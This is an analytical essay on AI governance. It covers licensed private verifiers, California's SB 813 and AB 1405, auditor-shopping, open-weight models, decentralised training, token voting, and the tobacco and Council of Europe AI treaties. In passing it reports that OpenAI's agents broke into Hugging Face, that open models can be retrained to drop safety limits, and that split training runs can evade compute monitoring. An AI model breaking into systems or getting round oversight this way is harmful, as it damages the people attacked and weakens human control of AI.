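Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the design in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private bodies to achieve them. Every developer must buy oversight from one of these bodies but can choose which. The bodies write the detailed rules, test the models and compete for customers. The government checks their results and withdraws the licence of any body that falls short, so it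 needs to know how to measure safety but not how to write every technical rule.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a voluntary version of the scheme. A developer could opt in to oversight by a private body, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, people injured when a customer misused the developer's model could not sue the developer for compensation. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection law would still be allowed.

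This reward could attract developers even without a legal duty to join. If a developer expected misuse lawsuits to cost it $50 million a year and oversight to cost $20 million, it would expect to save $30 million a year by joining. But if oversight failed to prevent harm, the victims would have to recover their losses from whoever misused the model, and a fraudster or hacker may have no money.

Ball objects to a single central regulator partly because he thinks traditional regulation would adapt too slowly to keep its rules up to date. Developers update their models almost weekly, and many legal thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability late in training. He also thinks several approaches to oversight should compete, because nobody yet knows which is best.

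Ball's other objection is that if a market leader persuaded a central regulator to adopt its favourite test, the whole industry would have to use it. With several private bodies, a developer could choose one that used a different test. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, so the framework and the bill are not independent endorsements of the idea.

### How SB 813 shrank

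The first versions of SB 813 were close to Ball's proposal. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have licensed private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Each body would have needed a plan for keeping risks acceptable, including those from cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control. The bodies would have had the power to certify models and withdraw their certificates. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. To win, the injured person would have had to produce evidence to overcome that presumption.

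By June 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption and instead proposed a seven-member state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), shows how several groups tried to change the proposal. The governor would have appointed five of the members, and Encode, an AI advocacy group, objected that this gave one branch of government too much influence. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to let the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint one member each. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to judge AI standards in fields as different as health care and transport.

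TechNet, the trade association that later supported Anthropic in court, opposed the bill because Ohio and Connecticut were working on different schemes. TechNet and the Chamber had earlier signed a joint letter against AB 1405, the bill to register auditors, complaining that AI auditing had no comprehensive standards. Each objection has some merit, but a legislature that accepted both would have left AI audits without standards and without a commission to write them.

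The final bill had neither the commission nor its two levels of standards. It had the Government Operations Agency choose the verifiers. The governor appoints that agency's secretary, so the legislature lost the two seats McNerney had conceded. The Chamber's criticism may have persuaded legislators to drop the commission, or they may not have wanted a second one beside the e-safety commission in another bill. The Senate approved the final bill 37 to 0, after passing an earlier version 31 to 7.

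### What the two laws require

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the agency to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider their technical expertise, their independence from the companies they assess and how they handle conflicts of interest. It can suspend or end a designation. It must also convene AI safety experts, engineers from competing AI companies and others in working groups on standards.

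As in Illinois, the developer can pay the verifier, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member who wrote AB 1405, has said such contracts can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

SB 813 omits two central parts of Hadfield and Clark's design. The state sets no level of safety that a model must reach, and no developer has to hire a verifier. Developers who volunteer get little in return. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm analysis published on Mondaq, suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating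 factor but calls the exact meaning unclear. The clause does not mention what the audit found, so a developer might cite one that had exposed serious faults, although the other side could then show the court those faults.

AB 1405 applies to more auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law must register with the agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 1119, signed the next day, already requires one such audit, an independent child-safety audit of chatbot operators, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Auditors' annual fees fund the registry. In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

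Registered auditors cannot check their own work or audit a company in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also cannot assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a responsible job at the company in the area being audited. An early version would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final text only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit, so they could take one as soon as it ends.

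The auditor gives its report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. Illinois, by contrast, gives state officials access to the audits it requires and makes developers publish summaries.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it supported both California bills, while the Business Software Alliance, another trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI's support is weak evidence about its motives, since neither law requires it to hire an auditor. In June, Anthropic had proposed a more demanding framework, under which developers of advanced models would have to give access to independent evaluators, who could publish their criticisms. Governments would consider licensing the evaluators and paying them from public or pooled money.

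### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Competition among verifiers protects against capture through strict rules, because smaller developers can leave a verifier that demands needlessly expensive tests. A government that disliked a developer would also find it harder to shut that developer out through several private bodies than through one agency of its own.

Competition among verifiers can worsen capture by weak rules, because a developer needs only one lenient verifier and can choose which one to hire. Suppose an unsafe model has a 70% chance of failing each verifier's tests, and the results are independent. With a single verifier, the model passes 30% of the time. If the developer can try four verifiers and use the best result, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Under AB 1405, a developer could commission several audits and show customers only the favourable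 report. Auditors must keep their records for ten years, so someone who later sued might find the unfavourable reports.

Credit-rating agencies had a similar arrangement before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The American government recognised certain agencies, and many rules for banks and funds relied on their ratings. But the companies that issued securities chose the agencies and paid them. An issuer of mortgage securities could ask several agencies how they would rate a deal and hire the most generous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, so shopping for ratings explains only part of the failure.

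Becker and Milbourn tested the effect of competition more directly in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). They studied corporate bond ratings during a period when a third agency, Fitch, was taking business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Where Fitch gained more of the market, the other two agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. This is strong evidence against the assumption that verifiers will compete on accuracy, at least when the company under review pays the verifier.

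Hadfield and Clark would have the government revoke the licences of lenient verifiers. This works where failures are common enough to count, as car accidents are, but AI disasters would be rare. Suppose a strict verifier approves models with a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and a lenient one approves models with a 1% chance. If each has approved ten models, the strict verifier has a 95% chance of a year without a disaster, and the lenient one has a 90% chance. Officials could not use the verifiers' records to tell which one was lenient until far too late, so they would have to retest some of the models themselves.

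The market for AI verification would also be small. If five frontier developers each hired a different verifier, each verifier would have one customer and could lose all its income by failing that customer's model. Verifiers with many smaller clients would depend less on any one developer but might lack the expertise to test the most advanced systems.

### Auditors chosen by lottery

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how much these incentives can matter. Gujarat already required highly polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits, and the factories chose and paid the auditors. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly place 233 of 473 factories under new rules for two years, while the rest kept the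 old system.

Under the new rules, the factory no longer chose its auditor. A lottery assigned one, and a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee. Other technicians revisited some factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulate pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the results probably came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

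The researchers introduced the lottery, the pooled payment and the repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. AI is also harder to check than smoke. Technicians can compare measurements of the same chimney, but competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, partly because they used different tests.

Under California's laws, as under Gujarat's new rules, the state decides who may audit and can remove auditors who break its rules, and a verifier's fee cannot depend on a favourable result. But developers choose and pay their own verifiers, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. Neither California law provides for a lottery, a central pool or routine retesting by the state, and neither rewards accuracy. Audits were also mandatory for Gujarat's factories, so they could not avoid a strict auditor by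 skipping the audit.

The agency could fix some of this without new legislation. AB 1405 lets it adopt further standards on auditors' independence, and it could probably use that power to restore the 12-month wait before an auditor can join a company it has audited. A central pool would almost certainly need new legislation, because the registration fees are allowed to cover only the cost of running the registry.

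### Who licenses the verifiers

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an executive order that moved the deadline for publishing the verifier criteria up to 1 May 2027 and asked experts to advise on tougher rules. Hadfield was one of the advisers. The recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent verification during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

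These changes would add the two parts of Hadfield and Clark's design that SB 813 lacks. But if developers could still choose their verifiers, a compulsory audit would give them a stronger reason to look for a lenient one, since a bad result could keep a model off the market. A lottery would remove that choice, but it would also give a central body more control over verification. The officials who ran it would have little say over which verifier a developer got, but they could favour friendly verifiers when deciding which ones could enter.

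Ohio's proposal and Connecticut's pilot could lead verifiers to shop around too, and get their licences from the least demanding state. For compulsory audits of frontier developers, the federal draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have prevented this by having a national centre license and discipline the verifiers and receive their results. Companies and the White House would then have had only one licensing body to influence.

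## Open weights, distributed training and token voting

When private verifiers need a licence, officials still decide who may check an AI model. Some engineers and investors would rather use the technology to spread control, so that no official or company can easily take it back. They publish models for anyone to run, train models on computers with many owners, or let holders of digital tokens vote on decisions.

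### What a download gives the user

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own computers, examine it and train it further. The developer cannot read their questions, raise the price or switch the model off. If a government ordered the developer to withdraw the model, existing copies would keep working.

Retraining can remove some of what a government or owner has built into a model, including the political limits in Chinese models. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions on subjects that China censors, and published the result. Perplexity knew which limits to look for, but a user who does not suspect that a model secretly favours its owner or a government has no reason to remove that bias.

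The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* explains that open-weight models lack the training data and code that come with fully open-source models. Without the data, users cannot check whether a model learned from state-scripted news. They also have no right to the developer's next model, and few could afford the computing power to build it themselves.

Even running a large model takes more than a home computer. A model with a trillion parameters, at four bits each, fills 500 gigabytes, about 16 times the memory of a top consumer graphics card. Most users would have to rent computers, but they could choose among many cloud companies offering the same model. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

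Buyers of closed models have less choice. Three providers account for roughly 88% of American companies' use of AI through software interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, a company that develops open models, so he has an interest in presenting this concentration as a danger.

### How far behind open models are, and who pays for them

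The research group Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The true gap may be larger, because developers can train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. If that ratio held for Epoch's index, the lag would be nearer eight months. But private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, which may make those models look worse than they are. For hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October.

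Most of the leading open models are Chinese. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026 and called it the most capable American open-weight model, but three Chinese models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8) beat it on a coding test, according to The Indian Express's *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*. Alibaba funds Qwen and has invested in Moonshot, which makes Kimi. GLM's developer, Z.ai, has taken money from Alibaba, Tencent and Chinese local governments, while a hedge fund originally financed DeepSeek. The Manhattan Institute attributes part of China's strength in open models to state subsidies.

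Open weights depend on a few large companies and, in China, on the state, any of which can stop their publication. Alibaba already offers some Qwen models only through its own service, and Meta kept Muse Spark closed for its first six months. Users could keep the old weights, but an old model loses much of its value as newer ones improve.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade to make the American supply of open-weight models more reliable. AI companies that wanted an antitrust exemption for cooperating on security would have to publish the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. But a company could keep its models closed by giving up the exemption, and an evaluator whom the company had won over could fail any model the company didn't want to publish.

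### A release nobody can recall

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). The main objection in the same article is that nobody can monitor people's use of a model or cut off their access once they have downloaded it. Anthropic, by contrast, screens questions to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close a user's account. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

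In September, Anthropic published a report calling GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but a test by Epoch AI supports part of its concern. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could use those fixes to identify the flaws and write working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

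Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used open models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026, because it could not get access to sufficiently capable closed ones, according to a software executive quoted in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. A closed developer's filters may be unable to distinguish a defender's question from an attacker's.

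A lag of six or seven months gives software makers some time to use closed models to find and fix flaws before open models catch up. This helps only with harms that defenders can prevent quickly. Nobody can immunise a population against a new pathogen in six months, so the case for publishing a model is much weaker if it could help someone make such a pathogen. A rule that blocked only the most dangerous releases would require someone to test each model first. Supporters of open models already suspect the leading closed developers of wanting such rules to shut out competitors.

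### Training one model in many places

Open weights let many people use a model that one company trained, and distributed training might let many people train one together. Developers normally train a model in a single data centre because the chips have to update each other several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Home connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years to train at typical home upload speeds if the computers exchanged every update in full.

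DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes these exchanges much rarer. Each site gets a copy of the model and a share of the training data, trains alone for up to 500 steps, and then shares the total change to its weights. The sites average these changes, update the model with the average and start again. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes the finished model slightly worse, and the effect grows with the number of sites. Epoch roughly estimates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one data centre to reach the same quality.

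In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest training run of this kind, which anyone with suitable hardware could join. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and sent only the largest changes, compressed to 1/146 of the size of the full update. Together, these methods cut traffic by a factor of about 4,400. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023.

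Covenant-72B still took far less computation to train than frontier models. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word. With 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, that comes to about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that xAI used 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 in 2025, about 1,000 times as many. Internet training runs have been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that internet projects can gather enough chips to do so this decade.

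The run also kept some central control, since a validator scored the contributions and chose which ones to use. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars. A smaller run in 2026, Pluralis-8B, was more decentralised. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributing machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days, with help from a few of the organisers' machines.

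Large developers can use the same methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls training "decentralised" only when it has no central coordinator, and "distributed" when one organisation coordinates many sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a distributed run in which a dozen sites share a power demand of 10 gigawatts, which no single place could easily supply. Kryś and colleagues expect such methods to reinforce the leading companies' dominance, because those companies have far more chips and can copy any improvement that volunteers discover.

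Splitting up a training run also makes it harder to regulate. A law that applies above a computing threshold works only if officials can find out how much computing a developer used, which is easiest when the run needs one enormous building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of dividing 100,000 advanced chips among 20 data centres. Inspectors who watched only sites with more than 10,000 chips would miss all of them. A government that wanted to break an agreement could afford to split its training runs even if this made them 30% more expensive, which is a problem for draft treaties that limit computing power. Cloud companies could look for split runs by comparing customer records, but the sites may exchange data too rarely to leave much trace. In one run over the internet, they exchanged data only once every 38 minutes.

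Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the computing that triggers the EU's extra duties for advanced models. If training runs over the internet keep growing 20-fold a year, one could reach that threshold in about a year, and a fully decentralised run would have no operator whom the Commission could fine or order to stop. For now, a state or a large company is much more likely than a decentralised group to evade a limit on training. Catching one would mean inspecting many smaller data centres, so distributed training, which some people hope will spread power, could give governments a reason to demand more power.

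### One token, one vote

People who build a model together must also decide who may change the project's rules and spend its money. Many blockchain projects leave this to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which keeps its rules in software on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. Members hold tradable tokens and vote on proposals, and the software can carry out the result automatically. Each token usually carries one vote, so members with more tokens have more votes, as shareholders with more shares do in a company.

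*Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of voting in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). One study found an average turnout of 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary corporations, and another found 1% to 2% in the latest votes it examined. In 342 DAOs, holders with more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together controlled 76.2% of the voting power.

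Suppose a DAO has a million tokens. Three large holders own 100,000 each, and 10,000 small holders own 70 each. The large holders propose to pay themselves from the common fund, and every small holder opposes it. If 6% of the small holders vote, they cast 42,000 votes and lose to the large holders' 300,000. The proposal passes with 88% of the votes, although 600 of the 603 voters opposed it. To defeat it, 43% of the small holders would have to vote. Each of them owns only 0.007% of the tokens and so has little reason to study the proposal. In Stigler's theory, the same problem keeps the public from organising.

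Quadratic voting reduces the advantage of large holdings. In the version suited to tokens, a holder's votes equal the square root of the tokens held. If a DAO had three holders with 100,000 tokens each and 600 with 70 each, each large holder would have 316 votes and each small holder about 8.4, so the small holders would win by about 5,020 to 949. But a large holder could divide 100,000 tokens among 1,000 accounts, each with 100 tokens and therefore 10 votes. If all three did this, they would have 30,000 votes and win. To prevent this, the DAO would have to check that each account belonged to a different person, and whoever ran the checks could exclude opponents.

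In delegated voting, members who don't want to follow every proposal lend their votes to someone who does. If 4,000 of the absent small holders had chosen a delegate who opposed the payment, it would have failed by 322,000 votes to 300,000. However, a delegate with that many votes is an obvious target for a bribe, and members who were too busy to vote are unlikely to watch their delegate closely. Balietti and colleagues also discuss AI agents that would vote on behalf of inattentive members. If most members used the same model, its developer could influence the result without owning any tokens.

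Outsiders can also buy control. In 2024 a large holder known as Humpy accumulated enough tokens in Compound, a lending project, to pass a proposal that sent some of Compound's money to a vault under his control, according to Balietti and colleagues. Many members called it an attack, although he had won the vote. In April 2022 an anonymous attacker took $182 million from another project, Beanstalk, after borrowing enough tokens to win a single vote. A company could capture an AI project with tradable votes by buying enough tokens, without persuading anyone.

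### Asking the public what a model should value

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tested a method that gave each participant an equal say. They asked about 1,000 Americans, broadly representative of the population, to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions online. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed unsuitable and duplicate statements, kept those with support across different groups of opinion, and rewrote them as a "public constitution". About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution.

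The researchers then trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. Both models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on a standard test. Ordinary people's preferences can therefore change a model's behaviour without making it less useful, at least in a small model. Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for its products, but when it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had taken one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights.

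In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to difficult questions and explain their choices. It compared their views with its Model Spec and found that they mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages and postponed or rejected other changes.

Critics of public participation doubt that the participants represent the wider public. The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues that the people who turn up are usually activists, academics and professionals, and that an organised minority can capture the process. Recruiting a representative sample largely meets this objection. The larger weakness of both experiments is that the company chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which answers to use.

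In 2017 Ireland's citizens' assembly, made up of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair, recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament put the question to a referendum in 2018, and about two-thirds of voters agreed. An AI company could similarly promise not to change its model's specification without the consent of a randomly chosen panel. Lobbyists would find it hard to win over a new panel in advance, because nobody would know who its members would be. But the panel would probably depend on the company for information about the model, so the company could still mislead it.

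The Cosmos Institute would rely more on institutions that already have expertise and can refuse to use a model. A medical licensing body could reject an unsafe diagnostic tool, for example, and an insurer could charge more to doctors who used it. Developers would have to satisfy many such bodies at once, which makes capturing any one of them less valuable. The institute concedes that these checks apply to how people use AI and leave a handful of companies in control of the most powerful models.

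## Two binding treaties compared: tobacco control and the Council of Europe's AI convention

Medical licensing bodies and insurers can refuse to work with an AI system, but they cannot place legal duties on a government, as a binding treaty can on those that ratify it. Two existing treaties take opposite approaches to industry. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in force since 2005, requires governments to protect health policy from tobacco companies. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, lets each government choose how to apply the treaty's duties to companies.

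### What Article 5.3 requires

In 2000 a committee of experts reported to the World Health Organization (WHO) that tobacco companies had spent years undermining the WHO's work. The committee relied on internal company documents that American lawsuits had made public. Companies had tried to get the WHO's budget cut, turned other UN agencies against it and paid scientists who passed as independent. While governments were negotiating the treaty, British American Tobacco, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco wrote a voluntary marketing code, which they hoped would make strict international rules unnecessary.

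The treaty now has 183 parties. The United States signed it in 2004 but never ratified it. Article 5.3 obliges the parties to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. The article does not specify which contacts with companies are acceptable, so the parties agreed on detailed guidelines in November 2008.

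The guidelines rest on the principle that the tobacco industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with public health. Under them, officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and those meetings should be transparent. Governments should refuse partnerships with the industry and reject voluntary agreements as substitutes for law. Officials who work on tobacco policy should declare any past jobs in the industry and any plans to join it. Governments should not send tobacco employees to the treaty's meetings, and should treat state-owned tobacco companies like any other tobacco company.

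Article 5.3 is legally binding, but the guidelines are closer to agreed advice on how to comply with it. The parties report on their own progress. No international inspector checks whether a minister has met a tobacco lobbyist, and no court fines a government that breaks Article 5.3.

### How far governments apply it

Campaigners have built an independent measure of compliance, the Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index. In each country, a civil society group answers 20 questions using public evidence such as news reports and government records. The questions cover the industry's part in making policy, its charitable projects with government, the benefits it receives, unnecessary meetings, transparency, conflicts of interest and preventive rules. Each question carries up to five points, for a maximum of 100, and a higher score means more interference.

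The 2023 edition covered 90 countries. Brunei had the lowest score, 14, and the Dominican Republic had the highest, 100, followed by Switzerland with 96. Neither of the two highest scorers had ratified the tobacco treaty. That fits the idea that Article 5.3 helps, but governments close to the industry are also less likely to ratify. Philip Morris International, for example, runs much of its business from Switzerland. Brunei also has almost no legal tobacco trade that could interfere with policy.

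The index has other weaknesses. The people who score it campaign against the industry, and a government that hides its meetings can look better than one that publishes them. The index also adds up points for unlike things, so a country could get the same total for letting companies help draft a law as for accepting their donations to schools. The index is more useful for finding particular failures than for ranking countries.

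Ratification does not guarantee a good score, and a rule against industry influence is hard to apply when the government owns all or part of a tobacco company. Japan is a party to the treaty, yet it was among the worst performers, and Japanese law requires the government to own at least a third of Japan Tobacco. In China, the same state organisation regulates tobacco and runs the world's largest cigarette maker.

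Some governments have applied Article 5.3 only in part. In 2010 the Philippines' civil service commission and health department barred officials from dealing with tobacco companies unless regulation strictly required it. But an older law still gives the industry its most valuable official contact, a seat on the committee that oversees tobacco regulation.

Article 5.3 also gives watchdogs a standard to apply. After a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman criticised the European Commission in 2016 because most of its departments did not publish all their meetings with tobacco lobbyists. She did not have to prove that any meeting had changed a law, which most attempts to show capture fail to do. The Commission resisted, and a further inquiry found similar failings in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory has also complained about the consultants who worked on the EU's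 AI code of practice, but that complaint has to rely on general rules about conflicts of interest because no similar treaty clause applies.

### Why AI is a harder case

Birhane and colleagues compare AI companies' methods with those of tobacco companies, but a regulator could not treat the two industries identically. Health officials can learn what cigarettes do from hospital records and independent laboratories, while AI officials often need a developer's help to find out what an unreleased model can do. The tobacco guidelines let officials meet companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and an equivalent exception for AI would cover many meetings.

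AI also has large benefits, so a government may reasonably work with a company to detect cancers or translate court documents. A ban on partnerships makes sense for tobacco, which kills many of its regular users, but a similar ban for AI would deprive hospitals and courts of useful tools. It would probably also push governments to build their own systems, which they could shape to serve their own purposes.

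The AI industry is also harder to define. A tobacco company makes or sells tobacco, but banks, hospitals, car makers and armies all develop or adapt AI. A rule that kept all of them out of policymaking would exclude many of the people AI policy affects, including some of the customers whose lobbying counters the developers' lobbying. A workable rule might apply only to frontier developers and the people they pay.

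Several of the tobacco rules would transfer more easily. Governments could disclose their meetings with developers and the wording developers ask for, require officials to wait before taking jobs at companies they regulated, and refuse to accept voluntary pledges in place of legislation. Engineers could still explain test results to regulators under these rules.

### How the AI convention was negotiated

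The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It began studying a possible AI treaty in 2019 and adopted the final text in May 2024. It calls the treaty the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Governments that join must, among other things, assess AI's risks to human rights and democracy, give people enough information to challenge decisions made with AI, and provide a way to complain.

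According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and seven other non-European states joined the negotiations, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry participated alongside governments. But Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the United States had got the drafting moved to a smaller group, open only to governments that might join the treaty. Tobacco negotiators wanted to exclude companies but generally welcomed health campaigners, whereas the AI drafting group excluded both companies and campaigners. This probably hurt campaigners more, because a large American developer could still speak to the American delegation.

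One of the main disputes was whether the treaty should cover companies. Euractiv reported in January 2024 that the United States wanted the treaty to bind public bodies and let governments decide whether to include companies. Allies including Britain, Canada and Japan agreed, while the European Commission opposed the idea. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, wrote that it had always thought the treaty should cover private actors and regretted that the finished draft "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as quoted in CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

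### The choice in Article 3

Article 3 of the final text (Council of Europe, 2024, Treaty Series No. 225) deals with companies. Paragraph 1(a) requires governments to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a firm that runs a benefits system for a ministry. For all other private activity, paragraph 1(b) only requires governments to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's purpose.

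Each government must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's main principles and duties directly to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time, but either way it must still respect its existing human rights obligations.

The second option could be very weak. The explanatory report lists "industry agreements to facilitate self-regulation" and non-binding guidance among the measures governments could use to carry out the convention. Under the tobacco guidelines, governments should reject such agreements. A government might therefore try to meet its duties under the AI convention by citing an agreement like the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI companies promised to monitor their own models. Other parties could object that the accord concerns dangerous capabilities and does little about discrimination or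 privacy, but the explanatory report would not rule out a better-targeted voluntary agreement.

Three early declarations show the range of choices. According to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, Norway will apply the convention's principles and duties directly to private actors, the EU will apply them to companies through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take other appropriate measures. Norway has therefore promised to apply the rules on equality and remedies to a recruitment company that uses unfair software in Oslo, but Ukraine has not specified what it would do if the company used the same software in Kyiv.

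The EU's declaration ties the treaty to a law that the EU can amend. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. Ten weeks later, the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months. The convention was not yet in force, and a delay of that length would probably not have defeated its purpose. Still, companies that wanted weaker duties could get them by lobbying the EU to amend the law through which the treaty would apply to them, without needing to lobby the Council of Europe.

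It is less certain that Article 3 itself is a product of capture. The clause suited American developers, but the public evidence shows pressure from governments and does not show that companies asked for it. The American delegation had its own reasons to want the clause. Human rights treaties traditionally bind states, Congress had passed no general AI law, and a treaty imposing duties on companies would have struggled to win the required two-thirds majority in the Senate. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also links the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

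A compromise may also have been worthwhile, because a treaty that covered companies fully but that the United States refused to sign would have had less reach on paper. In practice the concession has achieved little so far, because the United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

The drafts show smaller changes too. The Council of Europe circulated a December 2023 negotiating draft with rival wordings in brackets. One version of its preamble called for "lawful, ethical, non-discriminatory, accountable, safe and transparent" AI, where the final preamble refers to "fostering trustworthiness". This probably matters little, because a preamble creates no duties and the final text has separate articles on several of these qualities. But it illustrates how a specific commitment can become vague without anybody having to defend the change in public.

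### Exemptions for security, defence and research

Article 3 also limits what the convention requires of governments themselves. Under paragraph 2, a government need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Paragraph 4 excludes national defence altogether. The European Commission (2025) describes national security activities as excluded from the convention's scope, which slightly overstates the exemption, since a government could choose to apply the convention to them.

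These exemptions cover much of what the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed. Autonomous weapons are a matter of defence, so the convention would not limit them. Mass surveillance could fall under national security if a government described it that way. Human rights law would still apply, but the convention's extra duties to assess risks, inform people and hear complaints would not.

Some exemption for national security is legitimate, because an intelligence agency cannot notify a suspected spy that software is analysing his messages. Few governments would have joined a treaty that required such notice. A narrower clause could have allowed secrecy towards the public but required a judge or a parliamentary committee to review each system. The convention requires governments to try to stop AI from being used to undermine elections, courts and the separation of powers, but a leader who wanted to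 misuse AI in this way would have an incentive to call his plans a security matter.

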